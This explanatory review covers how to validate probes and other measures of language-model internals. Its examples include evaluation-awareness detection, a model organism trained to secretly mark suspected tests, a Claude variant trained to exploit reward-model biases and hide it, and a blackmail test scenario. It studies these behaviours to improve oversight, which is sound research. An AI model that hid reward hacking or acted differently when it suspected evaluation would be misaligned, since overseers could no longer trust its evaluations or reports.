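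The other measures ranked the models very differently. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters had the highest probe score (AUROC 0.860), although models with up to 2 billion parameters scored close to chance on the transcripts. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.676 on the transcripts but 0.508 on Devbunova's prompts, in which a multiple-choice format no longer indicates a test.

The results also depended on the choice of probe. When Nayan and colleagues reworded one set of questions, Gemma 2 9B's own accuracy at recognising tests fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%. A classifier fitted to the model's activations still separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of at least 0.98, but a simpler probe, built from the difference between average activations, stayed near chance on the same questions.

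Nayan and colleagues conclude that awareness consists of at least three weakly related parts: what the activations contain, what the model recognises when asked, and how easily rewording changes its answers. The results rule out a strong positive link between some of these measures, since the correlation of −0.11 across about 35 models has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.2. But unreliable measurement could explain part of the weakness of these links. Each model's probe score came from the best of 15 to 47 layers, and for many models the average over all layers was close to 0.5. The order of the models on that measure may therefore be partly due to chance.

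A single awareness score is hard to defend in either case. By the formula for Cronbach's alpha, an average of transcript classification and the probe would have an internal consistency of 2 × (−0.11)/(1 − 0.11) = −0.25. A model could get a middling score by doing well on one and badly on the other. An index can be useful even if its parts don't agree. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's condition that need not correlate. But nobody treats an Apgar score as a measure of one underlying trait, and an awareness index built this way would need a reason for including each part. Evaluators can avoid the problem by reporting "recognises tests in transcripts" and "probe separates test questions" as separate results.

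### Models with planted properties

In all these comparisons, nobody knows which conversations made the model suspect a test. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a property into a model and checking whether a measurement detects it. They call these models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study.

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) modified Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They first trained it on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional company whose models add a § to an answer whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training discouraged the model from discussing tests or the § in its reasoning. The resulting model adds a § when it believes it is being evaluated but rarely mentions this in words, so the presence or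 absence of the § gives researchers a label for every prompt.

How often the model adds the label depends on what it is told about its situation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the model added the label to 5.0% of answers normally and 94.3% when its instructions described an evaluation. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the rate fell from 99.7% to 0.1% when the instructions stated that this was not an evaluation. The label works poorly for tasks with software tools, where the rate was at most 6.3% even when the model was told about the evaluation.

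Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the § sign from activations recorded before the model wrote it. They built every detector on the original Qwen model, so none had been trained on what § meant. They tested ten linear probes, the Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into likely words, and an activation oracle, which is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations. The table shows the AUROC of the best detector of each kind just before the model began its reasoning.

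| Material | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user messages) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

These medians overstate how well the detectors work. Donnelly and colleagues chose the best of ten probes and the best of 22 versions of the Jacobian Lens using the same results that the medians summarise. The BBH figures also reflect a surface cue, since every BBH prompt began with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. Without BBH, the median is 0.527 for the probe, 0.657 for the lens and 0.562 for the oracle.

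The best probe was trained on reasoning in which the original model mentioned a test. Four directions built by contrasting prompts about evaluation and deployment did worse, with medians of 0.45 to 0.56. Three of the four came from earlier work, two of them from *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*. One of those two had a median of 0.485, yet steering along it raised the rate of § on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.2%. Steering along a direction can therefore change a behaviour strongly even if the direction is useless for predicting when the behaviour will occur.

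### Putting activations into words

The activation verbaliser that Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview is half of a system called a natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works. The verbaliser receives one activation vector and writes a short description. A second network, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training rewards both for a close match, measured as

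fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error / variance of the activations).

The reconstruction score is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. The trained systems scored 0.6 to 0.8. A high score doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two networks could in principle have developed a private code. But paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in their ordinary meaning.

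Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. Its training material included a fictional study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent then had to find out why the model behaved oddly.

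Agents with the autoencoder could find the cause without seeing any of the training data, which earlier tools hadn't reliably allowed. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. However, agents that could search the early training documents did well by finding the fictional study directly, and the autoencoder added nothing. The autoencoder also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found, and the output of a version trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models.

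One remaining alternative explanation is that the verbaliser sometimes describes what it learned in training instead of what the activation contains. It began as a copy of the planted model, so it had learned about the fictional study too. Giving it activations from an ordinary copy of Haiku would help to distinguish the two sources. Either source is enough for an auditor who only wants to discover the motive, but the verbaliser's description counts as a measurement of the activations only if it comes from them.

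The best evidence from a natural case concerns an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one example, the verbaliser's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's text, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions led the researchers to guess that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples in the training data.

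Other methods supported more of the descriptions. When a calculation tool returned 492 and Opus reported the correct answer, 491, the descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer before using the tool. An analysis of which SAE features influenced the output supported this. In another experiment, a prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and turned the difference between the two versions into a steering direction. Steering with it produced more odd numbers than steering with a random direction. The set-up was fragile, though, and the original behaviour didn't reappear on Anthropic's public service.

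The descriptions also contain many errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the input text, which can be verified by reading it, and found that a substantial share were false. This share hardly changed during training. General themes were more often right than details. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, the verbaliser named a specific chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. Claims about the model's thoughts can't be checked against the text and may have a different error rate.

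For evaluation awareness, the researchers sampled 50 tokens per transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the description of any token referred to a test. The share of transcripts counted as aware rose when they steered the model towards awareness and fell when they steered it away. It fell or stayed the same in all 11 evaluations when they made the test prompts more realistic. But the rule makes the absolute figure arbitrary. If each description had an independent 1% chance of a false mention, about 39% of transcripts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) would count as aware. In practice, false alarms were much rarer. The method flagged only 2 of 50 real coding transcripts, and both were about designing evaluations. It also missed cases, since Opus wrote about being tested more often than the method detected awareness in a test that tempted the model to commit blackmail. The researchers therefore recommend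 using the score to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is in a test.

### Planted and natural properties

A detector's success or failure on a planted property may not carry over to a natural one. Training on thousands of documents about a single rule could create an unusually clear internal signal, which would make detectors look better than they are. It could also create a signal unlike the one ordinary training produces, and then a detector that works on natural properties would fail the test.

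Donnelly and colleagues checked this by comparing the § sign with what the original Qwen model wrote in its reasoning on the same prompts. The sign tended to appear where the original model had remarked that a prompt looked like a test question (a rank correlation of 0.42). It had almost no correlation with remarks that someone might be testing the model's intentions (−0.09). Suspicion about intentions is common on safety tests and matters most to a safety team. A detector that correctly picked it up would score lower here, because the planted model usually wrote no § on those prompts.

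The usual reply is that a planted property is a minimum test. Donnelly and colleagues point out that their model relies on conspicuous cues, so a method that can't reliably detect its awareness gives little reason for confidence in harder cases. This reply holds for recognising exam questions but is weaker for suspicion about intentions, which the sign doesn't label. The study also used one base model and one training recipe, so several planted models made in different ways would provide a better test. A method that passes should then be tested on natural cases where the answer can be checked independently, as the faulty training data made possible for the Russian replies.

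### Separating capability from size and error

Larger models tend to do better on almost everything, which makes agreement between measures harder to interpret. If a reasoning probe and a reasoning benchmark both favour large models, they will correlate across models even if the probe has nothing to do with reasoning. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, proposed a way to separate size, measurement error and capability in benchmark scores. In simplified form, the proposal is

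b = Lf + e
f = w log n + u.

Here b is the list of a model's scores, adjusted for guessing and for the way scores level off near 0% and 100%. The list f contains the model's capabilities, L is how much each task depends on each capability, and e is error specific to a task, such as error caused by confusing instructions. The number of parameters is n, w is its effect on each capability, and u is the part of each capability that model size doesn't explain.

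Kearns fitted this model to 4,395 open models and 19 sets of reasoning tasks, assuming five capabilities. A standard model without size or the adjustment produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. This factor rose with model size, and Kearns regards it as a stand-in for size. In the full model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. But adjusting the scores without adding size gave nearly the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the adjustment seems to have broken up the dominant factor. The three factors still rose with size.

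Kearns compared the methods more directly by testing their predictions. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18, fitted the link between those capabilities and the missing task on the lowest-scoring 80% of models, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 3.561 for predictions from size alone, and the new method had the lower error on every task. Observational scaling laws, an existing method that also summarises the other scores but doesn't allow for task-specific error, had an average error of 1.473.

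The advantage of Kearns's approach over the existing method is uncertain. The approach did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). One task, which involves working out when someone could have done something, accounts for about 70% of the difference. Without it, the average errors are 0.89 and 0.99.

Researchers can apply the same test to an internal score. Suppose someone has a probe for uncertainty and wants to know whether it helps predict how often models give wrong answers on a new task. They would first use model size and existing benchmark scores to predict the error rates of models left out of the fitting, then add the probe's score and predict again. If the predictions don't improve, the probe adds nothing for that purpose, even if its score correlates strongly with the error rates by itself.

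## One score checked from start to finish

Suppose two research teams have each published a "hidden doubt" score for the same open model. Both scores and their results are invented for illustration. Each score comes from a linear probe on the activations at the last token of an answer, and is supposed to show when the model doubts something it has stated confidently. Both teams label an answer doubtful if the model contradicts it in at least five of ten further attempts at the question, and stable if the model never contradicts it.

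| Check | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Published AUROC | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Recomputed AUROC | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Random network | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Text-only baseline | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Matched items | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Rise in hedged answers under steering | 4 points (random directions: 3) | 22 points (random directions: 3) |
| New domain | 0.57 | 0.74 |

Each AUROC comes from 100 doubtful and 100 stable answers that were not used to fit the probe. The new domain is medicine, and the other AUROCs are for general-knowledge questions. The steering prompts came from both domains. Someone who saw only the published figures would prefer A.

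### Recomputation and random networks

Both teams supply their files, so an auditor can trace each score to a layer, a position and a formula. When the auditor recomputes the scores, B's AUROC is unchanged and A's falls by 0.01, a net change of 100 among the 10,000 pairs of answers. Even a change this small is unexpected for a saved probe, so the auditor should ask why. A's team might say it has refitted the probe since publication, and the auditor can accept this because no later step depends on a difference of 0.01. If the auditor had been unable to reproduce either score, the audit of that score would have stopped here. So far, each team can say that it computed a number from the model's activations.

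A probe on a random network scores 0.68 on A's items, so A's doubtful and stable answers must differ partly in their wording. On B's items it scores 0.55, which is close to guessing. The trained network beats the random one by 0.22 on A's items, which suggests that training contributed something. That contribution may be a better representation of the wording, so both audits continue.

### The text-only baseline

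A classifier given only the questions and answers scores 0.88 on A's items, just 0.02 below the probe. It can do this because most of the doubtful items ask for a date or a quantity, while most of the stable ones ask for a name.

The auditor can check whether the 0.02 is more than noise. Grolleau, Tibshirani and Chen (2025), in *powerROC*, a guide to sample sizes for medical prediction models, explain how to compare two AUROCs from the same cases. The standard error of the difference is

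√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂),

where r is the correlation between the errors of the two estimates. The standard errors here are about 0.023 and 0.025. If r is 0.5, the difference has a standard error of 0.024 and a 95% confidence interval of −0.03 to 0.07, so the probe may add nothing to the text. B's probe beats its baseline by 0.24, almost five times the standard error even if r is zero.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a result much like A's for a real probe. The probe, which predicted whether an answer was correct, was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline that used only the prompt. On obscure questions, it was 2.5 points less accurate. Both differences were within the variation between test sets. The paper notes that correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, and a model need not represent that relation.

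The type of question may be a real cause of doubt, since dates are harder to remember than names, but anyone can predict that doubt by reading the question. A's team still has no evidence that the activations add any information, and should stop describing the score as a view of the model's internal state unless it passes the next check.

### Matched items

The auditor now pairs each doubtful answer with a stable one that has a similar length and answers the same type of question. A falls to 0.63, while B scores 0.79.

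Grolleau and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty of an AUROC. With n cases in each class and an AUROC of θ, the variance is

θ(1 − θ) × [1 + (n − 1) × ((1 − θ)/(2 − θ) + θ/(1 + θ))] / n².

For θ = 0.63 and n = 100, the formula gives a variance of about 0.0015. The standard error is its square root, about 0.04, and the 95% interval runs from 0.55 to 0.71. Grolleau and colleagues recommend an interval no wider than 0.10, which would take 236 cases in each class here. A common rule of thumb is only 100. *Resolving power* (2023) shows that the formula is also less accurate for high scores, so the interval for A's original 0.90 is less accurate than the one for its 0.63.

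A still does better than guessing. Its activations may contain some information about doubt, or the matching may have missed a cue. The auditor can't tell which by comparing 0.63 with the random network's 0.68, because the two figures were measured on different items. The auditor needs to rerun both baselines on the matched set. But A's drop of 0.27 is about six times its standard error, so most of its original success depended on differences that the matching removed.

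The audit of A as a measure of doubt can stop here. A's team could fit a new probe to matched items, and that might work, but the result would be a new score that had to pass every check itself. B's drop of 0.03 is smaller than its standard error.

### Steering and the new domain

A's remaining results show what the team would have learned by continuing. Suppose the steering test used 200 prompts per condition, and the model hedged 30% of its answers without steering, 34% with A's direction and 33% with random directions. If we treat the conditions as separate samples, the 1-point difference between A's direction and random directions has a 95% interval of about −8 to 10 points. The test therefore gives no evidence that A's direction matters, but it can't rule out a moderate effect.

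A could serve as an alarm without having a causal effect, but it would have to work on new material. Its AUROC in medicine is 0.57, with an interval of 0.49 to 0.65, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing.

B's direction raises hedging to 52%, 19 points above the rate with random directions (interval about 9 to 29). Random directions may be easy to beat, however. In *SteerCheck* (2026), a steering direction clearly beat random directions, which were almost at right angles to it, but not stricter control directions made by randomising signs in the data behind it. These controls can retain part of the original direction, so *SteerCheck* recommends publishing how similar they are to it. Ferrara adds that a random direction usually disrupts later computation less than a steering direction of the same length, so its strength needs adjusting until the disruption matches. The present result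 shows that adding B's direction changes how often the model hedges, but B's team should run both controls to find out how specific the effect is.

In medicine, B scores 0.74, with an interval of 0.67 to 0.81. The drop of 0.08 from its original score has an interval of −0.01 to 0.17, so B may have lost anywhere from none to about half of its advantage over guessing. A hospital would need to choose its alarm threshold using medical cases.

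B's name can still be challenged. A model asked for the world's longest river might alternate between the Nile and the Amazon because people measure rivers in different ways, and the teams' rule would label its answers doubtful. The extra hedging under steering might also be a polite style. B's team could test these explanations by asking ambiguous questions whose possible answers are all well known, and by telling the model to write tentatively about easy facts.

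The evidence supports the claim that score A separates these two sets of texts. It also supports the claim that score B tracks a state that affects behaviour in the domains tested, but calling that state "doubt" needs a further argument.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

Each wording in the table requires the evidence in its own row and in the rows above it.

| Wording | Evidence required |
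|---|---|
| "A number was computed" | Other people can recompute it from the named model, layer, position and formula |
| "The score separates these two sets of texts" | A held-out AUROC clearly above 0.5, allowing for the choice of layer |
| "The property is decodable from the activations" | Better results than random networks and text-only baselines, and success on matched items |
| "The score predicts the property in these domains" | Success in every domain named, without refitting |
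| "The score tracks a state that affects this behaviour" | Steering or ablation effects well above those of control directions |
| "A validated measure of the construct for this use" | Agreement with other measures of the construct, weaker agreement with measures of rival constructs, reliable labels, and acceptable error rates at the chosen threshold on the model version in use |

An alarm that only has to predict errors doesn't need the steering evidence, as long as its name describes it only as a predictor. An operator may need nothing more than an "error alarm, validated for this chatbot."

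Labels need to be more reliable when more is at stake. *Measurement Without Validity* suggests a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system is deployed. The last two figures are the paper's own proposals. If a judge model decided which of B's answers contradicted each other, its agreement with other raters would need to reach the threshold for how the score is used.

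When results are mixed, the written rules in Ferrara's study call for reporting the lowest level of claim whose conditions are all met. For example, a model might detect changes to its activations but describe what the changes removed no better than an observer who saw only its output. The rules would then permit a claim that the model is sensitive to disturbance, but not that it has access to the content.

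Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about internals into three levels. Associational evidence, such as a probe's AUROC, supports the claim that a property can be decoded from the activations. Interventional evidence, such as steering, supports the claim that the activations causally affect behaviour. Counterfactual claims concern what would have happened in one particular case if the activations had been different. B's 22 points are an average over many prompts, so they don't show that doubt caused the hedge in any particular answer. Joshi and colleagues also argue that successful steering establishes a way to control behaviour, but not that the model represents doubt, which would mean that the network's own computation uses a variable for doubt.

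In a pilot study of 50 papers and 186 claims, 53.5% of the claims had wording stronger than the method supported. Counting conventional phrases such as "the circuit" more leniently reduced this to 47%. Language models classified the claims, and when seven models did so separately for the same claims, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%. The study is therefore good evidence that overstated claims are common, but its estimate of how often they occur is unreliable.

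The verbs are ambiguous. The study's coding rules treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but its checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational claim. Writers who mean that a probe can decode a property from the activations can avoid the ambiguity by saying that.

### When time or access is short

The auditor should start with the checks that take the least effort and are most likely to end the audit. Tracing the score comes first because it may take only an email, and the other checks are pointless if the score has no source. Next, the auditor should read about 20 items from each class and fit a text-only baseline. A laptop can fit the baseline on 200 short texts in minutes, and this would have exposed the weakness in A before anyone had to load the model.

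An auditor with a day to spare can test the fixed probe on matched items and on a few hundred items from the intended domain. The comparison with random networks can come next, because a probe that does well on matched items is less likely to get its score from wording. That comparison should come earlier if the claim is about what the model learned. A permutation test matters most for scores near 0.6 or for small samples, and is almost unnecessary for a held-out score of 0.90 on 200 items. Steering takes the most work and can wait unless the report makes a causal claim. Such a claim requires steering, so an auditor who has no time to run it should remove the causal wording.

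A reader with only a chat window can't recompute an internal score, but they can ask its author for the details of the calculation. If the author also got the score by chatting with the model, it wasn't measured from the model's internals, and the audit can end there. If the author published the test texts and labels, the reader can also fit a text-only baseline to them.

Asking the model to confirm the score doesn't help, because models did poorly in Ferrara's tests of self-reports. Barez and colleagues recommend checking self-reports against interventions. For example, if a model claims that a certain fact determined its answer, replacing that fact in the activations should change the answer. A chat user can only replace the fact in the prompt, which shows whether it affects the answer but not whether the model knows its own reasons.

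A chat user can still measure behaviour. They can ask each of 50 questions ten times, in new conversations and with varied wording, and count the questions that get contradictory answers. "The model contradicted itself on 12 of 50 questions" is a sound result that doesn't require activations. It may be more useful than either doubt score for deciding which answers to check by hand.

### What reporting checklists leave out

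Several published checklists cover parts of this procedure. Bean and colleagues wrote an eight-part checklist for people who build behavioural benchmarks. Dhar and colleagues examined the checklists that authors complete for ACL, the main association for language-processing research, and for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Joshi and colleagues offer a seven-item checklist for claims about internals. Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose that authors who make such claims list the assumptions behind them, test at least one, and explain what would change if it failed.

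| Checklist | Helpful items | Missing for measures of internals |
|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | Definition, confounders, sample size, error analysis | Layer and position, random networks, interventions |
| ACL and NeurIPS | Data splits, statistics, details for reproducing results | Construct validity and surface cues, as well as the above |
| Joshi and colleagues | Type of evidence, alternatives not ruled out, limits of the claim | A requirement to run any particular baseline |
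| Lin and Liu | Assumptions behind a causal claim | Probes that make no causal claim |

Dhar and colleagues list 22 recurring concerns about evaluation, and they count 8 that the ACL checklist addresses and 6 that the NeurIPS checklist addresses. A's team could answer every item in both checklists honestly, with public code, a proper data split and error bars, and still publish a classifier of question types as a measure of hidden doubt. Joshi and colleagues' checklist would do better, because it gives a probe that exploits text length as an example of an alternative explanation that hasn't been ruled out. But the team could list that alternative without testing it.

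Lin and Liu found no dedicated section on such assumptions in any of 30 interpretability papers. The coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could have missed one. A separate audit that also searched the main text of ten papers found none either, although six discussed some of their assumptions. One assumption for B is that steering changes hedging through the state the probe reads, not by making the model more polite.

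Other fields have useful additions. TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for medical prediction models, requires researchers to justify their sample size, according to Grolleau and colleagues. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) proposes ten items for studies that reconstruct imagined pictures from brain activity, including a baseline with no brain signal and a rule, fixed in advance, for choosing which reconstructions to show. If a cue stays on the screen while people imagine something, the researchers should also test how well the decoder does from the cue alone, a check similar to a text-only baseline for a probe. The checklist is a first proposal that its authors have tried on ten studies.

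The labels behind a score are easy to overlook. *Measurement Without Validity* surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of rater agreement. It also points out that EvalCards, a template for documenting evaluations, has no field for one.

The rows of the table for A and B could supplement any of these checklists, with space added for sample sizes and the source of the labels. A tick in each row wouldn't be enough, because authors may write code for a control and never use it. Ferrara's paper therefore gives every component a status. "Implemented" means the code exists, "executed" means it ran without producing a scored result, "validated" means it passed a specific test, and "scored" means the paper reports its results. Ferrara's own test of whether models mention a change without being asked ran 1,344 times, but it counts only as "executed"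 under these definitions.
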